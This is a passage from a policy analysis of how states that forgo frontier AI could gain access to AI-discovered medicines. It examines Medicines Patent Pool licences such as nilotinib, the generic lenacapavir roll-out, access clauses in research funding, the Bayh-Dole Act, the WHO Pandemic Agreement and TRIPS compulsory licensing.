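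Most patients with sleeping sickness or malaria can't pay much, so patents would have raised little money for these drugs, and donors had to fund the trials with or without them. DNDi has estimated that developing a new molecule costs it €60–190 million, including failures, which is cheap by industry standards. Even so, it delivered only about a dozen treatments in its first twenty years, most of them based on existing drugs. If AI systems produced hundreds of good candidates a year, donors giving at that scale could fund tests of very few.

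Publishing a cancer or Alzheimer's drug for anyone to use would give up the rich-country sales that could have paid for its trials. The owner could instead patent the drug only in rich countries, leaving the rest of the world free to copy it. Governments could also fund trials directly or pay prizes for successful drugs. Publishing protein structures, as DeepMind did, preserves those sales because a company can still patent the drug it designs from them, but the forgoing state then needs a licence for that drug.

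### States that never signed

Even if somebody pays for the trials, a published discovery has the same weakness as an unpatentable one, because states that never signed get it too. Suppose a government values the published discoveries at 10 and its own frontier AI programme at 6. It gets 10 if it signs and gives up the programme, and 16 if it doesn't. Raising the value of the discoveries to 100 makes no difference, because refusing is still better by 6. If only signatories got the discoveries, the government would get 10 by signing and 6 by refusing, so it would sign.

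This arithmetic makes licences look better than they are, because a non-member can already copy a drug if nobody holds a patent there, or override the patent if somebody does. It also treats the value of the cures and the value of a frontier AI programme as independent, but a government may want frontier AI partly for the cures it expects. If those cures account for 4 of the programme's value of 6, receiving them free cuts that value to 2, and a modest side payment might then be enough to persuade the government to forgo the programme. So open release can weaken the motive to build frontier AI, even though it doesn't reward anyone for stopping.

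Developer states could also make publication conditional, releasing each year's discoveries only while every state with a serious AI programme stayed in the agreement. If there were five such states, each would know that it would lose all future releases if it left. The threat would be much less believable with 150 members, since the developer states would have to punish the other 149 for one departure. Nobody could withdraw discoveries that were already public.

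### Results too dangerous to publish

Some discoveries should not be public at all. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the setting that steered their drug-design software away from toxic compounds. In under six hours the software generated some 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new structures predicted to be deadlier. The researchers described the experiment but withheld the new structures. Some useful research is also risky to publish, such as work on how a virus escapes the immune system, which helps vaccine designers but could also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

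Patents don't solve this, because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. A developer state would have to supply the finished vaccine, or let vetted scientists use the information under supervision. WIPO describes a commercial version of the second arrangement, in which companies run a tool on their own servers and sell access without handing over the model or its data. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which govern a model that predicts the effects of genetic changes, let Google choose which organisations receive the weights. Under either arrangement, the forgoing state again depends on someone else's permission. The developer state would also decide what counts as dangerous, and its companies would profit from a broad definition. Forgoing states would therefore want outside experts, cleared to see the withheld results, to review those decisions.

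## Voluntary licences and the Medicines Patent Pool

Companies will keep patenting the medicines they expect to sell, so a forgoing state would need a licence for most of them. Drug companies already grant licences for poorer countries. The best-documented ones come from the Medicines Patent Pool (MPP), a non-profit foundation in Geneva that publishes its contracts. Unitaid, an international agency that pays to bring new health products to poorer countries, set it up in 2010, when patients there were waiting years for newer HIV drugs. The MPP negotiates permission from patent holders to make their medicines and passes it on to generic manufacturers.

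### From a priority list to a sale

The MPP asks governments, doctors and patients which patented medicines matter most, and draws up a list. It then approaches the patent holders, who are free to refuse. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) reports that only 38.5 per cent of 83 products from the 2010 list entered the pool.

If a company agrees, the MPP signs a licence with it and invites generic makers to apply. It picks those that can meet the quality standard and offers them all the same sublicence, so that several firms compete on price. Each firm must then develop its own version, get regulators to approve it and find buyers, usually health ministries or international donors. The MPP helps with registration and collects sales reports every quarter.

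Supplying a medicine through the pool takes years even when it goes well. The pool describes the HIV drug dolutegravir as one of its faster successes. According to Galasso and Schankerman, the drug entered the pool in April 2014, and the generic makers Cipla and Mylan took sublicences that summer. They applied for World Health Organization approval in November 2016 and shipped none of the drug to poorer countries before spring 2017.

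### The nilotinib licence, clause by clause

In October 2022 the Swiss company Novartis licensed nilotinib through the pool, the MPP's first licence for a cancer drug. Nilotinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, mostly in patients whom the older drug imatinib no longer helps. The deal has two contracts. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Licence Agreement* (2022) with Novartis lets the pool pass on the company's patent rights. Every generic maker signs the second contract, the Medicines Patent Pool's *Licence Agreement* (2022) for manufacturers, and most of the terms below come from it.

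The field-of-use clause sets the purposes for which a manufacturer may sell the drug. The nilotinib licence allows any use that the regulator in the country of sale has approved, but a company could write a much narrower clause. If the tuberculosis molecule also worked against leprosy, a licence for tuberculosis alone would leave leprosy patients dependent on the originator. The nilotinib licence is stricter about the product, which must contain nilotinib as its only active ingredient. In an HIV licence, the same wording would rule out the standard treatment, which is tablets that combine several drugs.

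The licence covers 44 countries, including Malawi. But Novartis's patent on the molecule itself was due to expire in India on 4 July 2023, less than nine months after the signing. From then on, Indian factories could make nilotinib without permission and sell it wherever no other patent prevented it. The MPP's own expert advisers called the figure of 44 "essentially irrelevant" (Medicines Patent Pool, 2022). They counted 108 low- and middle-income countries, including Malawi, and 22 high-income ones where generic makers would soon be free to sell with or without the licence. Malawi therefore gained only a few months' right to buy from licensed factories, at a time when none was likely to have a product ready.

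The licence made a lasting difference in only seven countries, where Novartis held or had applied for later patents, for instance on the drug's crystal forms. These were Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines and Tunisia. The advisers estimated that 900 to 1,100 patients there needed the drug. Even there, a Pakistani company was already developing a generic, and Egypt had not yet granted the patents. The advisers disagreed on whether the deal was worth signing. Some feared it would set a low standard for future cancer licences, while others hoped Novartis and its competitors would license more once they were used to the pool. A forgoing state that received a similar list would need to check which patents were in force in each country, and for how long.

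The royalty is 5 per cent of net sales, and generic makers owe it only in the seven countries and only until the last relevant patent there expires. A firm with net capsule sales of $200,000 in Indonesia would pay $10,000. The money goes to a coalition that works on access to cancer medicines, not to Novartis. More than 60 per cent of the MPP licences that Galasso and Schankerman examined charged no royalty.

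To meet the quality rules, a manufacturer needs approval, or an import waiver, in each country where it sells. It also needs either World Health Organization prequalification (a check against international standards) or approval from a leading regulator such as the American or European one. It must apply for all of these within three years. These rules protect patients but exclude firms that meet only their own country's standard. A forgoing state that wanted the licence to support its own drug industry might find that none of its companies qualified.

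The export limits are meant to keep cheap capsules out of Novartis's main markets. A licensee may not sell in a country outside the licensed territory if a relevant patent is in force there, or supply a buyer it ought to suspect of reselling there. It must be able to trace every batch, and its packaging must not resemble Novartis's. But the contract does not bar sales in a country without a relevant patent, even one outside the territory.

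Manufacturers may not sublicense their rights, except to an approved local distributor in countries whose law requires one. The MPP can offer only the form of contract that Novartis agreed to, and Novartis may reject any manufacturer the MPP proposes on reasonable grounds. A health ministry therefore has no right to choose who will supply it.

The contract covers patents but does not require Novartis to explain how it makes the drug. Novartis warned licensees that it had never tested whether other crystal forms of nilotinib interact with food, or affect the heart's rhythm, in the same way as its own. A generic maker that uses another form has to find this out for itself. It must also share any improvement it discovers with Novartis and the MPP, and grant them a permanent, free licence to use it. Novartis agreed to waive, on request, legal protections on its data that would block registration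 in the territory.

The termination terms mostly protect Novartis and the MPP. The pool can end a sublicence immediately if a manufacturer sells where it isn't allowed to or repeatedly fails to report. For other serious breaches, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to fix them. After two years, the pool can also end the sublicence if it reasonably believes that the manufacturer's prices are keeping patients from getting the drug. If Novartis's own agreement with the MPP ends, every sublicence ends too, unless Novartis chooses to continue it directly.

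Novartis may enforce the contract as if it were a signatory, but governments and patients in the territory have no such right. If a manufacturer never registers the drug in Malawi, the MPP can cancel its sublicence, which leaves Malawi with one fewer potential supplier. An AI agreement could improve on this by giving the forgoing state a right to complain and obliging the developer state to find a replacement supplier.

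The Medicines Patent Pool's *From innovation to access* reports that, three years after the signing, generic makers had supplied 1.2 million capsules in El Salvador, Indonesia and the Philippines, enough to treat about 800 patients for a year. El Salvador was not one of the seven countries, so if the advisers' analysis was right, a generic maker could have sold there without the licence. The pool's work in finding and supporting a manufacturer may still have helped.

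### Licences signed and medicines sold

By the end of 2025 the Medicines Patent Pool (MPP) had licensed 44 products from 22 patent holders, and generic makers had supplied 62.14 billion doses to 148 low- and middle-income countries. These were mainly HIV treatments, used by some 26 million people in 129 countries. The MPP's *MPP Strategy 2026* (2026) reports that 40 products have been supplied. That figure includes separate children's versions of some drugs, so it does not show that 40 of the 44 licences succeeded.

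The strategy converts the doses into 168 million patient-years of treatment. The pool itself estimates that 6.7 million of these, about 4 per cent, would not have happened without its licences. Most of the other patients would presumably have received generics anyway, from firms with direct licences or in countries without patents. The licences may still have made their treatment cheaper, and the pool estimates the savings at $2.6 billion.

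The MPP's strategy for 2026 to 2030 aims to bring new products to poorer countries sooner and more cheaply, spread manufacturing across more regions, and prepare for health emergencies. The MPP plans to sign six to eight new licences in those five years. It had hoped for ten between 2023 and 2025 (Ravelo, 2023, *Medicines Patent Pool has a plan to get drugs to low-income nations*) and signed six. The new target is therefore between one and two licences a year, down from two. If AI systems began to produce dozens of useful medicines annually, the pool would need far more staff and far more willing companies to license even a minority of them.

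A signed licence also doesn't mean that anyone sells the drug. Galasso and Schankerman studied 173 products for HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. They compared the change in licensing after a drug entered the pool for a country with the change over the same years for drugs and countries outside it. They had data on launches and sales for only 32 countries. The table gives their estimates for one drug in one country.

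| | Outside the pool | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generic maker holds a licence | 11% | 84% |
| Chance that a licence leads to a launch | 62% | 12% |
| Chance that a licensed generic is on sale | 7% | 10% |

The last row is the product of the first two. Licensing rose by 73 percentage points and launches by three. The gap arises because the MPP licenses a whole territory at once. A firm that wants to sell in Vietnam may receive rights for Bolivia in the same contract and never use them. Outside the pool, firms tend to negotiate only for countries they intend to enter.

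The drugs in the pool might have differed from the rest in ways that affected licensing. Galasso and Schankerman therefore repeated the analysis using only drugs from the 2010 list, comparing those whose owners agreed to pool them with those whose owners did not, and found a similar jump in licensing. The launch figures are less secure because many of the licences were less than five years old. The 32 countries were also mostly middle-income and included few of the African countries where the pool's drugs matter most. The peer-reviewed version, *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024), still found a much smaller effect on launches and sales than on licensing.

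They also found that patent holders became less active in a country once the pool covered it, but generic makers took years to start selling there. For the first four years, the chance that anyone was selling the drug fell by about five percentage points. After that, the quantity sold rose by around 61 per cent while total revenue hardly changed, which implies lower prices. Patients in a newly licensed country could therefore be worse off for a while. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the patent holder to keep supplying the drug until a generic is on sale.

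Lucy Xiaolu Wang, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reached a more favourable result. Her paper *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (2019) combined licensing contracts with records of public drug purchases, clinical trials and approvals, and compared changes for drugs inside and outside the pool. Her summary in The Conversation, *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, covers more than 100 countries from 2000 to 2017 and reports a 7 per cent rise in the generic share of HIV drugs bought. Companies in the pool did not cut research, and firms outside it ran more trials on pooled drugs.

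The two studies are compatible. The purchase records mainly cover African countries where international donors pay for HIV drugs, while Galasso and Schankerman's sales data come mainly from elsewhere. Licences seem to lead to sales more often where there is already a large buyer. Wang's finding about research is reassuring, but the pool covers markets where companies earned little to begin with, so the finding doesn't show how they would respond to losing exclusive sales in rich countries.

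### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, prevented nearly all HIV infections in two large trials. In late 2024, before US regulators had approved the drug for prevention, its American maker, Gilead Sciences, licensed six generic manufacturers directly rather than through the MPP. The licences are royalty-free and cover 120 low- and middle-income countries.

The Indian company Dr. Reddy's was the first of the six to receive US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a generic, announced on 2 November 2026. The approval is "tentative", meaning that the product meets American standards but cannot be sold in the United States until Gilead's patents expire. Boston 25 News' *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes* gives Gilead's US list price as $28,218 a year. The generic will cost $40 a year, roughly one seven-hundredth as much and about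 the same as daily preventive pills.

The generic was approved only 16 months after Gilead's product. The licences came early, but Dr. Reddy's also received money and technical and regulatory support from Unitaid, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Wits RHI, a South African research institute. In return, it committed to the $40 price in September 2025. allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval* reports that the company also secured a faster review by combining prevention and treatment in one application. A government that copied only Gilead's licence, without the funding and regulatory work, should not expect the same speed.

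Supply was still short at the end of 2026. allAfrica's *U.S. FDA Approves First Generic Injectable Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention* (2026) reports that over 125,000 people in ten African countries had started on Gilead's own injection. The Clinton Health Access Initiative estimates that 20 million people worldwide need preventive HIV medicine. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) reports that the first generic supplies reached Zambia around 1 December, a year after the country introduced Gilead's version, and that demand had far exceeded Gilead's supply. The manufacturers and donors expected wider availability in 2027. Other national regulators still had to approve the generic, and clinics have to test people for HIV before every injection.

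People starting lenacapavir take tablets as well as the injection, because the injection alone is slow to reach a protective level. On 25 November, Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warned that there were no generic tablets, and that this could undermine the roll-out of the generic injection. The lack of tablets could delay new patients even though the licences, the price and the FDA approval were in place.

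Gilead's list of 120 countries, announced in October 2024, left out several middle-income ones, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, although volunteers in all four had taken part in one of the two main trials. Their governments have to negotiate a price with Gilead or consider overriding its patents.

### The countries that companies leave out

The omission of Brazil and Mexico fits a wider pattern. The World Bank sorts countries by national income per head, and the line between its lower-middle and upper-middle groups was just under $4,000 in 2018. Galasso and Schankerman looked at countries within $500 of this line when a drug entered the pool. The licence covered the country in 56 per cent of cases below the line and 18 per cent above it, although the two groups were similar in population, HIV rates and health spending. The MPP's managers told them that companies often use the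 line to decide whom to include, so a country that grows slightly richer can lose its chance of a licence.

Companies behave this way because a licence costs them little where they expected few sales. The MPP makes the same argument when it seeks new partners. In its strategy document, it tells patent holders that licensing lets them reach countries with limited commercial returns while they keep their own factories for "higher margin markets".

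Suppose a company expects annual sales of a new cancer drug to be $40 million in Norway and $50,000 in Malawi. If it licensed generic makers to supply both countries, and they sold the same quantity at a tenth of the price, a 5 per cent royalty would earn it $200,000 a year from Norway and $250 from Malawi. After royalties, it would lose nearly $40 million a year in revenue from Norway and less than $50,000 from Malawi. Licensing Norway could also lower the company's prices elsewhere, because some governments base their own prices on what other countries pay.

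Higher royalties might widen the territory somewhat. In *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, a later presentation of their results, Galasso and Schankerman (2022) concluded that companies granted direct licences in low- and middle-income countries mainly in the hope of royalties. Among countries with similar numbers of HIV patients, such licences were more common where incomes were higher. The MPP has already used a special royalty arrangement to add countries, and it plans further work on incentives. Higher royalties could help a country like Brazil but would do much less for Norway, because a royalty large enough to replace the company's lost profit would make the generic almost as expensive as the original. Norway would gain a second source of supply but no real saving.

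Most of the pool's licences cover infectious diseases, which are concentrated in poorer countries. Companies will guard drugs for cancer and Alzheimer's disease more closely because these have large markets in rich countries. When discussing the cancer drug nilotinib, the pool's advisers argued that future cancer licences should include middle-income countries with better health services, where more patients could receive the drugs.

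If a developer state left licensing to its companies, their licences would probably cover Malawi but might not cover Brazil, and they almost certainly wouldn't cover France or the United Arab Emirates. Yet the agreement would gain far more from France or the Emirates forgoing frontier AI than from Malawi doing so. To offer either of them licences, the developer state would have to pay its companies for the lost sales or secure the rights before the companies owned them.

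## Access terms written into research funding

A laboratory is easiest to bargain with before it has discovered anything, because it needs money and nobody knows whether its research will produce a drug. Once a drug works, its owner can estimate what each country's market is worth and will want compensation for giving any of them up. A funder can therefore insist, before any discovery, on an access clause, a term in the funding contract that obliges the recipient to make the result available and affordable.

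### What the clauses require

Suppose a foundation pays a Californian laboratory to look for tuberculosis drugs. A licensing clause might oblige the laboratory to license any qualified manufacturer, or to keep the rights for certain countries when it sells the rest. A supply clause might require a set number of doses for those countries, or set a date by which the drug's owner must seek approval there. A price clause might limit the price to the cost of production plus 10 per cent, so that a course costing $20 to make sells for at most $22. The parties would still have to agree on which factory's costs to use and who may inspect its accounts.

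Some contracts also let the funder take over a project that the recipient abandons. This right needs a clear trigger, such as twelve months without work on the drug. To continue the project, the funder needs a licence on any older patents the drug depends on and a copy of the trial data.

DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) points out that a product passes through several organizations between early research and patients. Suppose the laboratory licenses its molecule to a start-up, and a drug company then buys the start-up's patents. The foundation funding the research has a contract only with the laboratory, so its access clause must require each owner to impose the same duties on the next. If one owner omits them, the foundation may have no claim against the company that sells the drug.

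### How funders differ

The Gates Foundation, one of the largest private funders of global health research, requires its grantees to make products "widely available at an affordable price", according to KFF Health News' *They Pledged to Donate Rights to Their COVID Vaccine*. Its standard grant agreement also gives the foundation a free licence that it can use if the grantee doesn't do this. The foundation aims to reach poor people in developing countries, so a rich state like Norway that had forgone frontier AI would get nothing from such a clause. A developer state that copied the clause would have to replace "developing countries" with a list of the states that had signed the agreement on forgoing frontier AI.

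DNDi, the non-profit developer behind the sleeping sickness tablets, runs its own research, so it can settle access terms before it starts work with a company. It asks for royalty-free rights to supply the treatment at cost plus a small margin in every country where the disease is common, whatever the country's income. Brazil, which companies often leave off their lists of eligible countries, would qualify for a treatment for Chagas disease. Companies can afford to agree because they expect little profit anywhere from treatments for these diseases.

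The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Norway and India founded it in 2017 with the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum. According to KFF Health News, its first access policy asked recipients to disclose their data and open their accounts to show what a vaccine cost. CEPI could also take over a project if the developer failed to deliver.

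Drug companies objected to CEPI's first access policy, particularly to an outside body setting the price of their products. In December 2018 CEPI's board replaced it with one that dropped most references to price. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which had helped to shape the original, called the revision "an alarming step backwards" and said that the first policy had contained enforceable commitments on pricing and patents, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*. The board stood by its revision in March 2019 and published a two-page response. Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy* quotes an MSF adviser who found "zero detail" in that response. CEPI replied that the first policy had only been an interim one and that its commitment to equitable access had not changed.

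CEPI had little bargaining power because it was asking companies to work on vaccines with small markets, and they could refuse. A developer state that offered a modest grant to a well-funded AI or drug company would be in a similar position.

In June 2020 CEPI and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, agreed to pay AstraZeneca $750 million for 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine for low- and middle-income countries. The University of Oxford (2020) announced that CEPI would lead on development and manufacturing and Gavi on buying the doses. A fixed number of doses is much easier to check than a promise of affordability, but COVAX, the scheme that distributed the doses, delivered later than planned. In *Access to information in COVID-19 contracts and agreements* (Scourse, 2022), an MSF adviser complained that neither this contract nor those of the British and American governments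 was made public when signed. Outsiders couldn't tell what CEPI had secured on price or delivery dates, or what it could do if the doses came late.

National governments often asked only for doses for their own people. The United States gave Moderna nearly $1 billion to develop a vaccine that government scientists had largely designed, then promised another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, or $15 each. KFF Health News found no guarantee in such American deals that the vaccines would be widely affordable. Moderna told investors it might charge smaller buyers up to $37 a dose.

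### Oxford's vaccine

The Oxford vaccine uses ChAdOx, a modified chimpanzee virus that carries genetic instructions into human cells. Sarah Gilbert, Adrian Hill and others developed it at the university's Jenner Institute, which had public and charitable funding. Oxford licensed the technology to Vaccitech, a company Gilbert and Hill had founded in 2016.

*How the 'Oxford' Covid-19 vaccine became the 'AstraZeneca' Covid-19 vaccine* (Garrison, 2020) reports that Oxford spent the first months of 2020 lining up manufacturers in several countries, including the Serum Institute of India, and gave none of them exclusive rights. Hill told the *New York Times* that he did not believe in exclusive licences during a pandemic. The university also published a licensing policy, and an LSE blog post summarises its "default approach" as non-exclusive, royalty-free licences for as long as the pandemic lasted.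 This default was not contractually binding, so the university could still make an exception.

Bill Gates urged Oxford's scientists to join forces with a large company, and on 30 April the university announced an outline deal with AstraZeneca. The licence, which the UK government's *Award Letter* lists as "Research Collaboration and Exclusive Worldwide Patent and Know-How Licence", took effect on 17 May. The Standard's *Billions at play in Oxford University AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine* reports that AstraZeneca paid $10 million up front and promised a further $80 million as the vaccine reached agreed milestones, plus a 6 per cent royalty on sales once the pandemic ended. Vaccitech had given its rights back to the university to make the exclusive deal possible, and was to receive 24 per cent of the royalties.

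In return, AstraZeneca promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and permanently in low- and middle-income countries. The value of that promise depended on how the contract defined the cost of a dose and the end of the pandemic. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, requested the licence under freedom of information law. The university first refused to release it or any of 30 related agreements, and published a redacted copy only after a formal complaint. Scourse reports that the university had blacked out the clauses that might have shown what it required of AstraZeneca and its sublicensees. The visible text defined neither the cost of a dose nor the pandemic period.

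Both definitions mattered. *AstraZeneca Picked A Date For The 'End' Of Pandemic* (KFF Health News, 2020) reports that the *Financial Times* saw an agreement between AstraZeneca and the Brazilian manufacturer Fiocruz that put the end of the pandemic at 1 July 2021. AstraZeneca began taking a profit that autumn, about eighteen months before the World Health Organization (WHO) ended its COVID-19 emergency. Scourse notes that the company kept the non-profit price only for the 58 countries in Gavi's programme, fewer than half of all low- and middle-income countries.

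South Africa was not among the 58. Fortune (2021) had reported in January 2021 that the country would pay $5.25 a dose for vaccine from the Serum Institute, more than twice the European price and well above the $3 limit that AstraZeneca had promised two months earlier.

The exclusive licence may still have helped more people than open licensing would have. The original network hoped to make tens to hundreds of millions of doses in 2021. According to Garrison, by October 2020 AstraZeneca had agreed to supply about 1.2 billion doses to the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, Brazil and Britain alone. It had also licensed the Serum Institute to make a billion for India and other poorer countries. But governments had paid for much of this in advance, and a non-exclusive network with the same money might also have grown quickly. Oxford could also have tried to limit AstraZeneca's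 exclusive rights to rich countries or to one year.

The scientists' funders could have changed the negotiation by requiring, years earlier, that any pandemic vaccine be open to several manufacturers. AstraZeneca might then have refused the deal, because its chief executive saw exclusive rights as the industry's main incentive to innovate. A state that forgoes frontier AI should still give more weight to a condition in an old grant than to a university's announcement, even a sincere one.

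### Inventions the US government pays for

In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal money, and a 1983 presidential memorandum extended similar terms to larger companies. These rules cover almost all the research the government funds, and they let it keep certain rights to the inventions.

One right the American government keeps in inventions it funds is a free licence to use them, or have somebody use them on its behalf, anywhere in the world. It can't transfer this licence to another country. An American aid programme might be able to rely on it when buying tuberculosis tablets for Malawi, but Malawi's health ministry could not.

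The government can also "march in" by requiring the owner to license other manufacturers. It may do so if, for example, the owner isn't taking steps to bring the invention into use or isn't meeting health needs. No agency used this power in the Act's first forty years, although patient groups petitioned for it several times because of high prices.

A less well-known provision, paragraph (c)(4) of *35 USC 202*, fits a benefit-sharing treaty much better. It allows a funding agreement to give the agency further rights, "including the right to assign or have assigned foreign patent rights", if the agency decides it needs them to meet American obligations under a treaty or similar arrangement. These arrangements include memoranda of understanding, so an agreement that the Senate never ratified could be enough. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the original 1980 text only let agencies sublicense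 foreign governments and international organisations. Congress added the outright transfer of patents in 1984.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, has a rule based on this provision. *Awards affected by international agreements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, says the foundation may require a grantee in an international research programme to transfer rights in an invention to a foreign government, as the programme's agreement provides. These programmes are joint projects, and the other country usually contributes to them, whereas a state that forgoes frontier AI would receive rights in work it had no part in. However, the wording of the statute does not seem to require a joint project.

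Suppose the United States had promised states that forgo frontier AI the right to make and import new medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote that promise into a grant. If a university used the grant to discover the tuberculosis drug and patented it in India, NIH could have the Indian patent assigned to a body like the Medicines Patent Pool. Indian factories could then supply Malawi without the university's consent.

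The right has to be in the funding agreement, so a treaty can't add it to existing grants that lack it. The Act's regulations let an agency name existing treaties in a grant. In long-running agreements, the agency may also reserve the right to add later treaties, but only for inventions made after it adds them. A developer state that expected to sign such a treaty would therefore have reason to change its grants before the negotiations ended.

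The agency must also show that it needs the patent to meet an obligation. It could hardly show this for any particular patent under a treaty whose parties agreed only to collaborate in good faith on distributing AI's benefits, as in Miotti's draft. The right covers only inventions made in the funded work, so it would not extend to a company's trial data, its manufacturing methods or its later patent on a once-daily tablet.

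Companies may also avoid research that comes with such conditions. In 1989 NIH began to include a "reasonable pricing" clause in its research partnerships with companies. It dropped the clause in 1995 because it had concluded that the clause was driving partners away. The number of partnerships then rose, though other changes in those years make it hard to say how much the clause had mattered. Companies might also resist a treaty clause that covered rich states that forgo frontier AI.

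### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, is the first attempt to make access terms a general duty of governments. It is not yet binding, and states can't sign it until they have adopted an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them (WHO, 2025).

Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and now aim to adopt it in May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress" at the talks that ended on 13 November, with three more rounds planned for January to March. 60 states must then ratify the agreement for it to enter into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

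Article 9.5 would require each party to develop and implement policies on access terms in publicly funded research on pandemic products, and on publishing those terms. DNDi describes it as one of the few binding commitments in the agreement, but governments may adapt the policies to their own circumstances and choose what the terms contain. The suggested terms include non-exclusive licences for manufacturers in developing countries, affordable pricing, access to technology for local production, publication of trial results, and following WHO's rules for allocating products. A government could probably comply with a policy that required very little of companies.

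The article would not help the tuberculosis patient in Malawi either. It covers access during international health emergencies, and WHO has not declared tuberculosis one, although the disease kills more than a million people a year. The duty to publish could be more useful, since it might have exposed the gaps in Oxford's licence before AstraZeneca started charging more.

The United States, which funds more medical research than any other country, will probably stay out of the WHO Pandemic Agreement. It says its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) in Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. An AI agreement could keep Article 9.5's duty to have a policy on access terms and add a minimum that no government could drop, such as a non-exclusive licence for every state that forgoes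 frontier AI.

### Computing power, data and money for AI research

Companies pay for most frontier AI with money from investors and customers, but governments fund many of the biologists and crop scientists who use it. Governments also own supercomputers and large collections of data. A developer state could attach access terms to its research funding and to the use of its supercomputers and data.

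Access terms are simplest to attach to grants, because the American treaty provision already allows for them. Time on a public supercomputer may not count as federal funding under Bayh-Dole, so the government would have to put the terms in the contract that each user signs. American national laboratories similarly set conditions on the use of their scientific facilities. Researchers who intend to publish can generally use the facilities free, while companies that want to keep their results private pay the full cost.

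A government could also offer cheaper computing to companies that agree to license their discoveries in forgoing states. Suppose a project needs computing that costs $2 million, and companies that accept the licensing clause pay only $500,000. A company working on malaria would take the discount, since it expects small profits in those states anyway. A company with a promising Alzheimer's drug would pay the full price to protect its sales in Norway. The government would therefore mostly get rights to drugs that companies were already willing to license. A compulsory clause would avoid this, but the Alzheimer's company could then rent computing power from a private supplier.

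Data gives a government more leverage when it has no substitute. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of protein structures that scientists had determined over decades, often with public money. Nobody had made licences for poorer countries a condition of using the archive. Conditions imposed now would come too late for the structures already public, and would burden scientists in forgoing states who use the archive freely. A government could instead attach conditions to data it has not yet released, such as national health records.

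To enforce access terms attached to health records, a funder would have to decide which discoveries owed something to the records. If a company trained a model on the records and a thousand other datasets, and the model helped to find 50 drugs, the company would argue that the records had contributed almost nothing to any one drug. A workable clause would have to cover every drug found with the model. Companies might then prefer to train without the records, which would mean fewer discoveries for anyone.

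A drug company that uses its own money, data and computers signs no funding contract. Companies can also divide their work between federal and private funding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bayh-Dole Regulations* (2013) allow researchers to take private money for separate investigations closely related to a federal project. A company could therefore study a bacterial enzyme with a federal grant and pay privately for the AI system that designs a drug against it. If it kept the two projects properly apart, the government would have rights in the findings about the enzyme but not in the drug.

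The government could still attach terms to support the company needs later, such as money for clinical trials or an advance order. By then the company has a drug and knows roughly what it is worth, so the terms will cost more. If the company needs neither, the government has to buy the rights or take them by law.

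## Compulsory licences and the COVID-19 waiver

A government that takes the rights by law normally does so by granting a compulsory licence and deciding what the owner is paid. Any member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can already do this with patents in force on its own territory, whether or not it has forgone frontier AI. A promise of licences therefore benefits a member only to the extent that it provides more than this power does.

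### What Article 31 requires

TRIPS does not restrict a government's reasons for granting a compulsory licence, but Article 31 sets conditions on how the government grants one. These conditions apply to crops and machines as well as medicines.

Suppose a Swiss company holds the Brazilian patent on the tuberculosis drug, and a Brazilian manufacturer wants to copy it. The government must judge the application on its own merits, so it can't open up every AI-discovered medicine in a single decree. A compulsory licence does not require an emergency, but the manufacturer must normally have tried and failed to get a licence from the Swiss company on reasonable commercial terms within a reasonable time. The government can waive this requirement in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or when the drug is for public non-commercial use, such as free treatment in state clinics.

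The licence can't be exclusive, so the Swiss company can keep selling its own version. The company must also receive "adequate remuneration", usually a royalty from the manufacturer, and can challenge both the licence and the payment before a court or another independent authority. TRIPS sets no rate. When India's patent office let the generic maker Natco copy Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib in 2012, it set a royalty of 6 per cent, which an appeal board later raised to 7. Natco charged about 8,800 rupees a month, compared with roughly 280,000 for Bayer's version. A government must also be ready to end the licence once the circumstances that led to it have passed, which may deter a manufacturer that would have to build a production line first.

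Article 31 is stricter for semiconductor technology. Governments may issue compulsory licences only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct, so a state that forgoes frontier AI could not use them to build an ordinary commercial chip industry.

The most important condition for Malawi is that production under a compulsory licence must be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market". An Indian factory that made 100,000 courses of the tuberculosis drug under an Indian compulsory licence could probably export 40,000. India has more tuberculosis patients than any other country, so a minority share of Indian production might be enough for several small African states. But India has no sleeping sickness, so an Indian company could not use an ordinary compulsory licence to make a drug for it.

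A compulsory licence covers only the patent, so the patent's owner does not have to share its manufacturing know-how. A regulator may also be unable to approve a copy while the law protects the originator's trial data.

### The Doha Declaration

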